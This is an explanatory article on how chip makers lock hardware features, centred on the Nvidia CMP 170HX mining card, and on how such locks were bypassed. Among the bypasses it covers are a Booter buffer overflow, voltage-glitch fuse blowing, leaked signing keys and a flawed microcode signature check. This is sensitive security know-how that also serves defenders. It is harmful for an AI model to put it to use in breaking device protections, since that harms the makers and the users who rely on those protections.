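Hiding memory was one of several restrictions on the card. Nvidia also slowed some kinds of arithmetic but not others. The card's 70 SMs have 64 arithmetic units each, 4,480 in all, and run at up to 1,410 MHz. The table compares the speeds that *All GB/s without FLOPS* measured on the 8 GB card with the full rate for 70 SMs, in trillions of operations per second.

| Type of work | Measured | Full rate for 70 SMs | Share |
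|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit fused multiply-add | 0.39 | 12.63 | 3% |
| 32-bit separate multiply or add | 6.29 | 6.32 | almost 100% |
| 64-bit fused multiply-add | 0.18 | 6.32 | 3% |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 42 | 50.5 | 83% |
| 32-bit integer | 12.5 | 12.63 | 99% |

A fused multiply-add calculates a × b + c in one instruction. It counts as two operations, so its full rate is twice that of separate multiplications and additions. Scientific and AI software use it constantly because matrix multiplication consists almost entirely of these calculations. The card performs it in 32-bit precision at one thirty-second of the full rate. Nvidia did not slow integer arithmetic, which mining relies on.

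The review describes the separate multiplications and additions as somewhat restricted because it compared them with a theoretical peak of 25 trillion operations per second. That peak came from a tool that used 128 arithmetic units per SM. The correct figure is 64, which halves the peak and means the operations run at full speed.

The throttle matters more for programs that do more arithmetic on each byte they read. At 0.39 trillion operations and 1,355 GB per second, the card can do about 0.29 fused operations per byte. The reviewer's electromagnetic simulation needed only 0.25, so it ran about as fast as the memory allowed. FluidX3D, a program that simulates fluids, needs about 1.7. It ran at 2,276 million cell updates per second at first, and at 7,684 million after the reviewer changed it to avoid fused multiply-adds, which is 90% of the speed of a 40 GB A100. Few programs are so easy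 to change. Many rely on libraries full of fused operations, and separating the multiplication from the addition also changes how results are rounded.

*Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) similarly found that the card's energy efficiency was comparable to the A100's on AI tasks that depended heavily on memory bandwidth and fitted within 8 GB. But many AI tasks need more memory than that. A language model with 7 billion parameters stored at two bytes each needs 14 GB for its parameters alone, so it would fit in the full 80 GB but not in the 8 GB that Nvidia left available.

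The connection to the host is also slow. The A100 can move 31.5 GB/s in each direction over PCI Express (PCIe), the standard link between a graphics card and a computer, and the reviewer measured 0.85 GB/s on the CMP 170HX. Loading 8 GB takes more than nine seconds at that speed. Two restrictions combine here. The chip runs the link at the speed of PCIe 1.0, the oldest version, and the missing capacitors reduce the lanes from sixteen to four. Replacing the capacitors alone would raise the nominal speed from 1 GB/s to 4 GB/s. (TechPowerUp lists the link as PCIe 4.0, but the review's tests and a screenshot published by KitGuru agree on 1.0.)

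The CMP 170HX's board has contacts for NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, but lacks the supporting components. Otherwise, it is nearly identical to the 40 GB A100's board. The reviewer repaired a broken CMP 170HX using leaked A100 circuit diagrams.

*All GB/s without FLOPS* still judged it unlikely that an owner could undo the restrictions by modifying the VBIOS, because Nvidia signs that firmware. It also noted that a bypass found in 2023 for the older Turing cards didn't work on Ampere. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* considered altering Nvidia's driver or using an open-source one, but warned that neither would work if the restrictions were in the GPU System Processor. The 2026 unlocks used other methods. One exploited a weakness in a security processor on the GPU, and the other used fault injection to blow fuses.

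### Faulty parts and sound ones

Binning explains why a maker would disable parts that work. Suppose that each of GA100's 128 SMs has an independent 3% chance of being faulty. An average die then has about four faulty SMs, and only one die in fifty has none. A maker would waste nearly every die if its product needed all 128 SMs, but can use almost all of them if the product needs 108. Every card has to match the specification, so on a die with four faulty SMs the maker also disables sixteen that work. If the same die went into a CMP 170HX, the maker would disable 54 working SMs along with the four faulty ones.

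The 3% is only an illustration, but the little available evidence looks similar. The researcher behind the fuse-based unlock, who publishes as Kate, found between 120 and 126 usable SMs on each of her cards, according to TechRadar. If so, between 50 and 56 of the 58 SMs that Nvidia had disabled on each card worked. Of the ten cards she examined, nine had 80 GB of healthy memory and one had 64 GB, as a package with one bad stack would. This is a small sample from one researcher, and used cards that still run may be better than average.

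A die with 120 working SMs has more than an A100 needs, so the SM count doesn't explain why Nvidia didn't sell these chips as A100s. Some may have failed another of Nvidia's requirements, such as by using too much power, or Nvidia may have had more chips than it could sell as A100s at the time.

The buyer has even less information. A disabled part can't be tested until someone enables it, and a quick test may miss memory that fails only when hot. The reviewer's card showed error correction as off, so a weak memory cell could corrupt results without warning. Because of the slow arithmetic, standard test programs drew only 60 to 75 watts from a card rated at 250, and the reviewer suspected a hardware failure until finding someone else with the same results.

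Asking the manufacturer may not help either. When Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, Tom's Hardware asked whether the sixth memory stack was missing, disabled or just a spacer. Nvidia said only that it was shipping products with five stacks.

### Why a blown fuse should only restrict

A locked chip usually still has unblown fuses, so the lock is permanent only if blowing them can't re-enable anything the lock disabled. TechRadar attributes this rule to Kate. More formally, if blowing fuses can change one fuse setting into another, the second setting must not enable anything that the first disabled.

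A chip with four fuses illustrates the difference. Its setting is written with 0 for an intact fuse and 1 for a blown one. In a restrict-only design, each fuse disables one of four sections of memory. In a design with cancelling fuses, the first two fuses disable sections A and B, the third cancels the first, and the fourth cancels the second. The maker sells both chips with the setting 1100.

| Fuse setting | Restrict-only design | Design with cancelling fuses |
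|---|---|---|
| 0000 (before the factory blows any) | All four sections on | A and B on |
| 1100 (as sold) | Third and fourth on | Neither on |
| 1110 | Fourth on | A on |
| 1111 | None on | A and B on |

An owner who can blow fuses can only disable more of the restrict-only chip, but on the other chip, blowing the last two fuses restores everything the maker disabled.

A maker might still want cancelling fuses because they let the factory correct a mistake, or sell a chip as a better model when demand changes. In a restrict-only design, a wrongly blown fuse permanently disables a working part. Caliptra also has a fuse that loosens a restriction when blown, by disabling anti-rollback for development. An anti-rollback counter only adds restrictions, since each additional fuse makes the chip reject more firmware.

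The rule can also fail without any fuse meant for cancelling. Suppose two fuses hold a code for the amount of memory, with 01 meaning 8 GB and 11 meaning 80 GB. Blowing one more fuse would then turn the 8 GB product into the 80 GB one. Swapping the two codes would prevent this at no extra cost.

A chip that breaks the rule has to stop its owner from blowing fuses. GA100 is supposed to do this by blocking writes to its fuses after it leaves the factory. Kate reports that she got past this protection and that blowing more fuses can then relax GA100's restrictions. She says another researcher independently found the same flaw. According to TechRadar, Nvidia hasn't commented publicly. If she is right, keeping parts of the CMP 170HX hidden depended on a write lock, and the permanence of fuses gave no protection once that lock failed. The same weakness would matter on any cut-down chip, including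 a version made for export.

Following the rule protects only what the fuses control directly. If firmware reads a fuse and then configures the memory controller, someone who takes over the firmware can ignore the fuse. This may be why the software unlock reached 64 GB on the 8 GB card without blowing any fuses. It recovered the hidden part of the four active stacks, which suggests firmware set that limit. The fifth stack stayed off until someone changed the fuses.

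## What happened when earlier hardware locks were attacked?

Owners were re-enabling disabled parts of chips long before the CMP 170HX unlocks. In the easiest cases, the maker had not signed the settings that disabled those parts.

### AMD chips without a signed lock

AMD's Radeon R9 Fury, a gaming card from 2015, uses the same die as the more expensive R9 Fury X. The die has 64 compute units, AMD's equivalent of SMs, and AMD sold the Fury with 56 of them enabled. Soon after launch, hobbyists found that an edited VBIOS could enable some of the other eight. The card did not require AMD's signature on its VBIOS, so it ran the edited versions. Some owners unlocked all eight units and others unlocked four or none, either because the remaining units were faulty or because AMD had disabled them in a way firmware couldn't undo.

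The BC-250 was even less protected. ASRock built this mining board around an AMD chip derived from the one in Sony's PlayStation 5. The die has 40 compute units, of which the PlayStation uses 36 and the BC-250 only 24. Tom's Hardware's *ASRock BC-250 used for Steam Machine duty gains third-party hack* reported that a hobbyist published a modified driver in 2026 that turns on the rest by changing the chip's settings each time the driver starts. On the CMP 170HX, only privileged firmware can change the equivalent settings for memory.

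The unlocked BC-250 ran four games 17% to 28% faster, although it had 67% more compute units. Memory bandwidth may have limited the gain. The sustained gain could be smaller still, because the tests used a clock speed that Tom's Hardware says is too high for the board's cooling. The boards use lower-grade PlayStation dies, and on some of them the extra units don't work properly, so the modified driver lets owners enable 32 or 38 units instead of 40.

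Neither unlock needed any of the five routes past a signature check, because no signature protected the settings. AMD also couldn't repair the cards it had sold, because their owners would have to install any stricter driver or VBIOS it published.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia put more protection around the RTX 3060's limiter, which halved the card's speed at mining Ethereum. The limiter was in the driver, but Nvidia said that "a secure handshake between the driver, the RTX 3060 silicon, and the BIOS" prevented its removal, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*. The card was supposed to reject any driver that had been edited to remove the limiter.

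In March 2021, Nvidia released a driver without the full limiter, so nobody had to edit the driver to get around it. This was a preliminary version for developers and Windows testers, and it contained internal code that lifted the limit in some configurations. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, pointed out that the card accepted it because it was a genuine, signed Nvidia driver. It had no expiry date, and Nvidia couldn't recall the copies in circulation. All the earlier RTX 3060 drivers had the limiter, so before this release owners had no unrestricted version to go back to.

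A tester at the German site Hardwareluxx measured 21.7 million attempts per second at the mining puzzle with the normal driver and 41 million with the faulty one, according to Hexus. But the faulty driver lifted the limit on only one card per computer, and Nvidia's check on the width of the card's PCIe connection still worked. The driver also ran only on Windows, while industrial miners mostly used Linux. The mistake therefore helped people with a single card much more than it helped the large mining operations that were buying up cards. Smith estimated that an unrestricted RTX 3060 earned about $5 a day in profit. At that rate, a card bought at the $329 list price would pay for itself in a little over two months.

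This was a flaw in approved code, and it lasted because the original cards could still run the flawed driver after Nvidia had withdrawn it. Nvidia soon released a driver with an updated limiter and required it for cards shipped from mid-May, as Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reported.

Developers of mining software then found ways to weaken the limiter on cards with ordinary drivers. In August 2021 an update to one mining program raised the speed of limited cards from 50% to between 68% and 70% of their full rate, according to TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021). In May 2022 NiceHash, a marketplace for mining power, announced that its program could reach 100% on all but two models. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* reported that the Polish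 site Benchmark.pl had independently confirmed this.

The two exceptions, the RTX 3050 and the 12 GB RTX 3080, had a newer version of the limiter. NiceHash raised them to 90% of their full mining speed later that month, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

NiceHash's program for those two cards needed a recent Nvidia driver, so it didn't rely on the faulty one from 2021. The signature check didn't prevent this because it can only establish that the driver came from Nvidia. A limiter that targets one kind of work also has to detect that work while the card is doing it. Miners write the programs that do the work, so they can keep changing a program and testing it on their own cards until the limiter no longer slows it. Nvidia responded with new versions of the limiter on new cards, but miners recovered most of the speed on those too.

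Even so, the limiter may have served Nvidia's purpose. The RTX 3060 went on sale in February 2021, about 14 months before NiceHash's full unlock, and Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, about four months after the unlock. For most of the time that the limiter was useful, most miners lost between 30% and 50% of a limited card's speed.

### "Signature lock broken"

In August 2023, two hobbyists independently released programs for writing VBIOSes to Nvidia cards. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA BIOS Signature Lock Broken, vBIOS Modding and Crossflash Enabled* (2023) reported that the programs bypassed signature checks on cards up to the RTX 20 series and vendor checks on cards up to the RTX 40 series. A vendor check stops an owner from putting, for example, an Asus VBIOS on an MSI card. But Peddie, in *Flasher plays dangerously with Nvidia cards*, wrote that the signature bypass also worked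 on cards up to the RTX 4090.

The headline is misleading because being able to write firmware to a card doesn't mean the chip will run it. Both programs are slightly modified copies of Nvidia's program for writing firmware. They can write a file to the card's memory chip that Nvidia's program would have rejected, but the boot ROM still checks the signed code at start-up.

One of the developers apparently said in the comments below TechPowerUp's report that the Falcon, the GPU's security processor, can still refuse a file after the program has sent it, and that only signed VBIOSes have full access on the RTX 30 and 40 series. For those two series, HotHardware's *NVIDIA's GeForce GPU BIOS Signature Lock Finally Defeated By New Modding Tools* likewise claimed only that existing VBIOSes could be moved between cards. The signature lock on the two series was therefore not broken.

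What happened on older cards is less clear. The same commenter claimed full access on the GTX 10 series and "half access" on the RTX 20 series, but didn't show what a card does when it restarts with an edited VBIOS. An edit might survive if it falls in an area that the signature doesn't cover. HotHardware hoped that the tools might help Nouveau, an open-source driver that can't raise the clock speeds of many older Nvidia cards because it lacks firmware signed by Nvidia. Three years later, Nouveau still can't raise them. The firmware it needs is not the VBIOS, so this doesn't show whether edited VBIOSes work on older cards. But if hobbyists had broken the security processor itself in 2023, someone would probably have used that to raise clock speeds in Nouveau by now.

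The gains were modest. The owner of an RTX 4090 could install a VBIOS from another board model to get a higher power limit, or raise the maximum voltage from 1.07 to 1.1 volts. One reader of Tom's Hardware reported swapping VBIOSes like this since the GTX 10 series. Neither program was reported to add memory or turn on disabled SMs. Nvidia can't stop people from running an altered program on their own computers, but it had no flaw to fix in the newer cards' chips.

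### RTX 4090 cards with 48 GB

An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory in twelve chips, all on one side of the circuit board. Nvidia's professional cards can have memory on both sides. Since the memory is on the board and not in the GPU's package, a workshop can move the GPU to a different board that has room for 24 chips.

Tom's Hardware describes how a Russian technician known as VIK-on upgraded an RTX 4090 to 48 GB with a kit that costs about $142 in China. The kit is a cooler and a two-sided board with most of its small components already in place. He moved the GPU and its twelve memory chips to the new board and added twelve more that he had salvaged from broken cards. Buying those twelve chips at $24 each would bring the cost of the upgrade to $430. Finished 48 GB cards sell for around $3,320 in China, while the RTX 4090's original list price was $1,599.

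The conversion is now a commercial service outside China too. A workshop in Michigan charges $1,700, tests each card for 48 hours and gives a 90-day warranty, according to the Russian site iXBT's *Владельцам RTX 4090 предлагают увеличить память с 24 до 48 ГБ* (2026). The conversion doubles the memory's capacity but not its bandwidth, because the GPU still has a 384-bit connection to its memory.

The converted card also needs a VBIOS that supports 48 GB, and accounts differ on where it comes from. Tom's Hardware describes "leaked, modified firmware", while PC Gamer's *Upgrading an RTX 4090 to 48 GB of VRAM is (slightly) easier* describes a leaked Nvidia BIOS. If Nvidia made and signed this file, the GPU's signature check worked, but Nvidia failed to keep the file from leaking. If hobbyists modified it, either the signature doesn't cover the memory settings or they bypassed the check.

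There is some evidence for each explanation. The comments about the 2023 tools suggest that an RTX 4090 needs a signed VBIOS, which favours a leak. Maruccia, in *Modders are upgrading Nvidia RTX 5080 cards to 32GB of VRAM*, speculates that people doing similar memory upgrades on newer cards are using information stolen from Nvidia in 2022. But Tom's Hardware reports that hobbyists have been able to turn off memory channels through firmware since the RTX 20 series, which suggests that the memory settings can be edited. Repairers used this to save cards with faulty memory, producing 20 GB versions of the 24 GB RTX 3090.

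A larger conversion is much less certain to work. In September 2026 a Shenzhen company listed an RTX 5090 with 96 GB of memory, three times the normal amount, for $3,888. Nvidia sells a professional card with the same die and 96 GB, so the die can support that much. But Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba* noted that the listing names a type of memory made only in 2 GB chips. With chips of that size, the 32 that fit on a two-sided board would hold only 64 GB. Hardwareluxx's *RTX 5090 mit 96 GB in China aufgetaucht* found no independent test showing that the card works.

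### Flaws in the checking code

The Tegra X1 is the Nvidia chip in the Nintendo Switch, a games console released in 2017. In April 2018 two groups of hobbyists, ReSwitched and fail0verflow, separately published the same flaw in its boot ROM. The ROM's recovery mode receives software over USB, and its code didn't properly limit how much data it copied from the connected computer. Someone with physical access to the console could use the flaw to take control before the ROM had checked any signature. Owners could then run other operating systems, homemade software and pirated games.

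Nintendo had sold almost 18 million consoles by then, and neither it nor Nvidia could repair them, because nobody can rewrite a boot ROM. The chip has fuses that can hold small corrections to the ROM, but only the factory can set them. That restriction stopped owners from changing the fuses, but it also stopped Nintendo from using them to repair consoles it had already sold. Nintendo used the fuses on consoles it made later in 2018 and switched to a revised chip in 2019.

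After this, people who wanted to unlock a new Switch used fault injection, with a small extra chip soldered inside the console. The fix made unlocking harder and more expensive, but not impossible.

Fault injection also worked on the next Tegra chip, the X2. The X1 was already known to be vulnerable to disturbances in its power supply. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021) reports that such a disturbance in the X2 could enable a hidden start-up program, which let the researchers run code with the highest privileges. They extracted the program's code and the keys that decrypt later start-up stages. These keys let an attacker read Nvidia's firmware but not sign new firmware. Nvidia confirmed the vulnerability and said that future generations would include protection against fault injection.

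AMD made a mistake in how its processors check signatures. The processors can load updates to their microcode, the low-level instructions that control how they carry out a program's commands, but they should accept only updates that AMD has signed. In February 2025, security researchers at Google announced that they could get processors from AMD's first four Zen generations, sold from 2017 onwards, to accept microcode the researchers had written.

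As on Nvidia's Tegra chips, the public key arrives with the update, and the processor compares a short hash of it with a stored value. AMD calculated this hash with CMAC, a function meant for two parties who share a secret key. Anyone who knows that key can construct different inputs with the same hash, so the check is secure only if the key stays secret. AMD used the same CMAC key in every processor the researchers examined, and it was an example key printed in a public NIST document. The researchers could therefore create a key pair whose public key had the same hash as AMD's, and sign microcode with the matching private key. They demonstrated this by making a processor's random-number instruction return 4 every time.

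AMD could repair processors it had already sold because the flawed check was in code that an update could change. It released firmware that replaces the weak hash function. An attacker needed administrator access to the computer, and the altered microcode disappeared when the machine restarted.

### Stolen keys

In February 2022 a criminal group called Lapsus$ stole a large amount of data from Nvidia. One of its demands was that Nvidia remove the mining limiter. The data it published included two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates and their secret keys. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them, and other criminals soon used them to make malware look like Nvidia software.

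Windows uses these certificates to identify Nvidia's software. GPUs use different keys to check firmware, and there is no public evidence that Lapsus$ obtained those. If Lapsus$ had published the firmware keys, hobbyists could have signed any VBIOS they liked, but the 2023 tools still relied on files that Nvidia had signed. Administrators can set Windows to block drivers signed with the stolen certificates.

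PC maker MSI lost more important keys. In 2023 extortionists published data stolen from the company, and the security firm Binarly found in it firmware signing keys for 57 products and Intel Boot Guard keys for 116 products. Boot Guard makes an Intel processor check a PC's earliest start-up firmware against a key chosen by the PC's maker. The maker stores a hash of that key in fuses, which MSI can't change on PCs it has sold. So for as long as an affected PC is in use, an attacker who can write to its firmware memory can install malicious firmware that passes the check.

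### Locks that held

Nvidia's signatures on GPU firmware have held up well by comparison. Before Nvidia introduced them on the GeForce 900 series in 2014, fraudsters often wrote false VBIOSes to cheap cards to sell them as more expensive models. HotHardware says the signatures eliminated the great majority of these fakes. The 2023 tools arrived nine years later and left the start-up check on newer cards intact. Nouveau's developers are skilled and had an obvious reason to look for a way around the signatures, but they have gone more than ten years without a usable one.

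Microsoft released the Xbox One game console in 2013, expecting owners to use their physical access to attack it. For at least ten years, nobody published a way to run pirated games on it. Microsoft also gave owners an official mode for running their own software, which removed one of the main reasons to break the lock.

Published attacks are a poor guide to how often locks fail. Hobbyists announce their successes but rarely write up months of failure, which makes locks look weaker than they are. Secrecy has the opposite effect, since states and criminals have reasons to hide their successes.

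| Case | What was locked | How the lock failed | Gain | Could the maker repair units already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radeon R9 Fury (2015) | Compute units, by unsigned firmware | No signature check | Up to 8 more units | No |
| Tegra X1 (2018) | Start-up, by boot ROM | Flaw in the ROM's code | Full control of the console | No |
| Mining limiter, faulty driver (2021) | Mining speed, by signed driver | Flaw in approved code, which cards kept accepting | Almost double the speed, on one card per PC | No, only new cards |
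| Mining limiter, mining software (2021–22) | Mining speed, by signed driver | Flaw in approved code | 90% to 100% of full speed | No lasting repair |
| Tegra X2 (2021) | Start-up, by boot ROM | Fault injection | Highest privileges | No, only later chips |
| Nvidia certificates (2022) | Drivers, by Windows | Stolen keys | Malware that looked like Nvidia software | Yes, by blocking the certificates |
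| MSI keys (2023) | PC start-up firmware | Stolen keys | Ability to sign firmware | Not where the key's hash is in fuses |
| VBIOS writing tools (2023) | VBIOS choice, by program on the host | Owner altered the program | VBIOSes from other boards | Not needed on newer chips |
| RTX 4090 with 48 GB | Memory, by board and VBIOS | New board and leaked firmware | 24 GB more memory | No |
| AMD microcode (2025) | Microcode, by signature | Flaw in the check | Ability to run altered microcode | Yes, if the owner updates |
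| BC-250 (2026) | Compute units, by driver settings | No signature check | 16 more units | No |
| GPU firmware signatures, RTX 30 and 40 series | VBIOS, by signature | Held against the 2023 tools | None | Not needed |
| Xbox One (2013) | Games, by signature | Held for at least ten years | None | Not needed |

Nobody in these cases factored an RSA key or worked out a maker's secret key from its public one, so a longer RSA key would not have stopped any of the attacks. The AMD microcode flaw comes closest to a break in the cryptography, since the researchers constructed a false key that passed the check. They could do so because AMD had used the wrong function with a published secret, but RSA itself was sound. In the other cases, attackers stole a key, exploited a flaw in the code, disturbed the circuits, or found that no signature protected what they wanted.

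Whether a flaw could be repaired depended on where it was and who wanted it fixed. Updates could deal with the AMD microcode flaw and the stolen Nvidia certificates because most owners wanted protection from intruders. Miners and Switch owners did not want the flaws fixed, so Nvidia and Nintendo could rely only on changing products they had not yet sold.

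## What did the 2026 CMP 170HX unlocks show?

The CMP 170HX's restrictions lasted about five years. In June 2026 Jon Pry, a researcher at Arizona State University, published a way to bypass many of them. He didn't need Nvidia's signing key, because he exploited a flaw in firmware that Nvidia had signed. In November a researcher known as Kate unlocked more of the card by blowing fuses that Nvidia had locked.

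### A flaw in Nvidia's own firmware

Pry's paper, *A Canary in the Crypto Mine*, is about the Falcon that handles security on the GPU. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked to remove a half-speed*, the flaw is in Booter, the signed program that checks and starts the GPU's main firmware. Booter copies data from the host computer without checking that it will fit in the available space. Pry used the resulting overflow to take control of Booter while it had heavy-secure privileges, the highest on the chip.

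The canary in the title is a standard defence against overflows. It is a known value that a program keeps next to important data. An overflow that reaches the data will normally overwrite the canary too, so the program stops if the value changes. Booter had this defence, but Pry bypassed it.

Signed firmware relies on five assumptions, and the one that failed here was that approved code has no exploitable bugs. The boot ROM accepted Booter because Nvidia had signed it.

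King of Computer Media's *Best-value modded AI card appears! NVIDIA CMP 170HX mining card cracked* (2026), a Taiwanese technology site's summary of the paper, explains that automated bug-finding tools tend to overlook this kind of copy because a separate circuit moves the data, and the program contains only a few instructions to start that circuit. But Nvidia made Booter easier to study by publishing a debugging version encrypted with a publicly known test key. Tom's Hardware reports that the bug was discovered after that.

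Heavy-secure firmware normally reads the GPU's fuses and applies the restrictions they record. With the same privileges as that firmware, Pry was able to make the GPU use different settings without changing the fuses.

### What the software recovered

Hobbyists turned the method into a free program. Tom's Hardware says Pry's paper supplied the technical basis, and TechRadar also credits earlier work by Amogh Munikote and others. The owner needs a modified driver but doesn't have to do any soldering. The new settings survive a card reset, according to King of Computer Media, but *NVIDIA CMP 170HX* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the change as reversible.

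By July, someone could rent a server with eight unlocked cards. *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, a thread on Nvidia's forum, reports test results from one such server. Each card had gone from 8 GB to 64 GB, the full capacity of the four memory stacks that Nvidia had left partly active, and all eight passed a test that compared every byte of memory.

The unlocks also restored arithmetic speed. Each card performed 32-bit fused multiply-adds at 12.6 trillion operations per second, up from 0.39 trillion on a locked card. This matches the full rate for 70 SMs, so the software had removed the throttle but had not switched on any more SMs. King of Computer Media gives the new speed as 94 trillion, which is almost certainly a mistake, because it also describes the increase as about 31-fold, and that would be only 12 trillion.

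AI programs do most of their arithmetic on tensor cores, circuits inside each SM that multiply small matrices. In the forum benchmark, an unlocked card's tensor cores reached 163 trillion operations per second in 16-bit precision. That is about half of Nvidia's 312 trillion rating for the A100, with about two-thirds as many SMs. Arithmetic on 8-bit integers stayed slow, at 44 trillion operations per second, or about a quarter of the card's 16-bit speed. An A100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit. Owners can mostly avoid this slowdown by choosing models that calculate in 16 bits.

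Reports differ on the speed of the unlocked memory. The forum benchmark gives 1,600 GB/s per card, but *100 dolarlık Nvidia ekran kartı yeniden doğdu*, from the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, gives 700 to 800 GB/s. The lower figure doesn't fit the benchmark's other results. One card ran a 72-billion-parameter language model at 27 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At four bits per parameter, this model takes up at least 36 GB, and the GPU has to read nearly all of it for each token, which requires about 980 GB/s. The higher figure is also doubtful, because four memory stacks can supply only 1,493 GB/s at the card's listed memory clock. The memory is probably about as fast as it was before the unlock, when an independent reviewer measured 1,355 GB/s.

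All eight cards together ran GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, at 30 tokens per second. The slow connection to the host made a large difference to how well they worked together. When each card handled its own block of the model's layers, the cards only had to pass small intermediate results along, and they read a long prompt at about 1,500 tokens per second. Dividing every layer among all eight cards needs far more communication, and the speed fell to about 630. (The second test used a slightly different compressed version of the model.)

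These posts are anonymous, and people whose cards failed may be less likely to report it. The posts are still better evidence than a table that another participant shared in *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*. The table lists speeds, labeled as estimates, of 2.5 to 4 tokens per second for an unlocked card on a 70-billion-parameter model. The measured speed on a slightly larger model was about seven times the top of that range.

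### How much memory does the 10 GB card have?

Reports are less consistent about how much memory can be unlocked on the 10 GB version. King of Computer Media says Pry expanded one to 80 GB, then wrote different values across all the addresses and read them back correctly. But when Tom's Hardware first covered the software, users had confirmed only 40 GB, and the site later reported that these cards use the package of the 40 GB A100. DonanımHaber describes 10 GB cards with Samsung memory that became unstable at 80 GB, and says some users had more reliable results at 32 or 40 GB.

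If the account of Pry's test is accurate, his card physically contained 80 GB. On a card with 40 GB, two addresses would have shared each memory location, and half the values would have come back wrong. Some 10 GB cards may therefore contain larger stacks than others. But the test shows only that the memory exists and worked at the time. Memory can pass one test and still fail when it gets hot or runs for days, and Nvidia may have put these packages in the cheaper card for that reason. The owner of a 10 GB card can reasonably hope for 40 GB but can't count on more.

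### Blowing the locked fuses

The software left the fifth memory stack and 58 of the die's 128 SMs switched off. It raised the connection to the host only from PCIe 1.0 to 2.0, and the connection still had four lanes unless the owner added the missing capacitors. Pry couldn't reach PCIe 3.0 or turn on the memory's error correction. According to King of Computer Media, he said he had found no way to do either, but didn't claim to have proved that these restrictions were secure.

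Kate found a method for several of them and published it on 10 November 2026, building on Pry's paper. She briefly disturbed the GPU's power supply, which caused an error that let her write to fuses the chip normally protects. Blowing more fuses on GA100 can relax its restrictions, so she could then switch on parts that Nvidia had disabled.

Tom's Hardware reports that she was careful not to enable any SM that Nvidia had marked as defective, since she couldn't undo a mistake. This suggests that GA100 records which SMs failed Nvidia's tests separately from which ones Nvidia disabled to make a cheaper product. If so, someone who can read the fuses knows more about a card's faults than an ordinary buyer does, although a part that passed Nvidia's tests in 2021 may have failed since.

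Nine of her ten cards reached 80 GB and the tenth reached 64 GB. Each card had 120 to 126 usable SMs, compared with 108 on a retail A100. Each took between one and 48 hours to unlock and needed physical rework and its own adjustments. The result also depended on the software unlock, because the driver still needs that modification to use the newly enabled parts.

Kate's cards can be faster than an A100, but this claim rests on a single benchmark. In 16-bit fused multiply-adds, an unlocked card reached 85.9 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s), compared with 72.5 for the A100. That is a gain of 18%, and the extra SMs explain nearly all of it:

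72.5 × 126 ÷ 108 = 84.6 TFLOP/s

TechRadar points out that the benchmark didn't use the tensor cores, so it provides little evidence of how fast the card would run AI models. The tensor cores did work on the software-unlocked cards and probably work on the additional SMs too, but measuring their speed across the whole card would require a separate test.

### How close is a converted card to an A100?

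Tom's Hardware writes that Kate's method removes all the limits the software had left and that her best card works with "the full feature set", although she hadn't tested its video circuits. TechRadar reports a less complete result. In its account, Kate herself marks error correction and partitioning as untested, along with the video circuits, and she hasn't finished the work on the board that NVLink needs. (Partitioning lets several users share one GPU as if each had a smaller one. Nvidia calls it Multi-Instance GPU, or MIG.)

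TechRadar's version is probably right, because it is more specific and relies on Kate's own list of what she tested. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if Tom's Hardware means only that the fuses no longer block these functions, since a function can still be unusable for other reasons. NVLink, for example, also needs components that the CMP 170HX's board lacks.

| 8 GB card | As sold | After the software unlock | After the fuse unlock |
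|---|---|---|---|
| Usable memory | 8 GB | 64 GB | 80 GB on nine cards, 64 GB on one |
| SMs | 70 | 70 | 120 to 126 |
| Connection to host | PCIe 1.0, four lanes | PCIe 2.0, four lanes | PCIe 4.0 after further work on the board |
| Error correction | Off | Off | Untested |
| Partitioning | Off | Off | Untested |
| NVLink | Off | Off | Incomplete |
| Can the owner reverse it? | – | Yes | No |

The missing functions matter more to a data centre than to a hobbyist, who can restart a chatbot at home after a memory error. A company that trains a model for weeks on many GPUs needs error correction and usually also needs fast links between the GPUs.

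### An AI model designed the board

Kate reports that GPT-6 Astra, an AI model from OpenAI, designed the small circuit board she used to disturb the power supply. Tom's Hardware describes it as a simple board based on an $8 microcontroller.

The model's contribution was limited. Power-supply faults are an old technique, and one had already worked on the Tegra X2. Kate chose the target, worked out what the fuses did and tested the cards. The model replaced an electronics designer, or saved Kate the time she would have needed to design the electronics herself. That still matters for a lock protected from hobbyists mainly by their lack of skills and equipment, because someone who understands the firmware may now need less help with the hardware.

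The other protection is that physical attacks can be hard to repeat. Ken Ashe, an analyst quoted by TechRadar, said that one success is a hack, while ten repeatable cards would be infrastructure. Kate had ten cards of her own, and by early December other owners had reproduced her result with a cheap, widely available hobbyist board, according to Popular AI. These reproductions make her claims more credible and show that the method doesn't depend on her particular equipment.

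### What happened to prices

Estimates of the card's price before the software unlock vary. DonanımHaber gives $100 to $200, Tom's Hardware about $250, and King of Computer Media $400 to $500 after miners first sold their cards. Prices rose as soon as the news spread. One participant in *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)* remembered a price of $200 before the announcement and $600 on the day, and another paid about $1,100 each for ten cards after hesitating for a week. Alibaba sellers reportedly told some buyers who had already paid $500 to $600 that they must pay double or cancel.

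By early August, the card's price had risen roughly tenfold, according to *Старенькие майнинговые карты Nvidia CMP 170HX взлетели в цене на порядок* (MPAK, 2026). Cards were cheaper in China, where King of Computer Media found them for 3,000 to 4,000 yuan (very roughly $500) when eBay listings were around $1,500. In November, after Kate's results, Tom's Hardware put the 8 GB card at about $3,000 and the 10 GB card at about $2,500.

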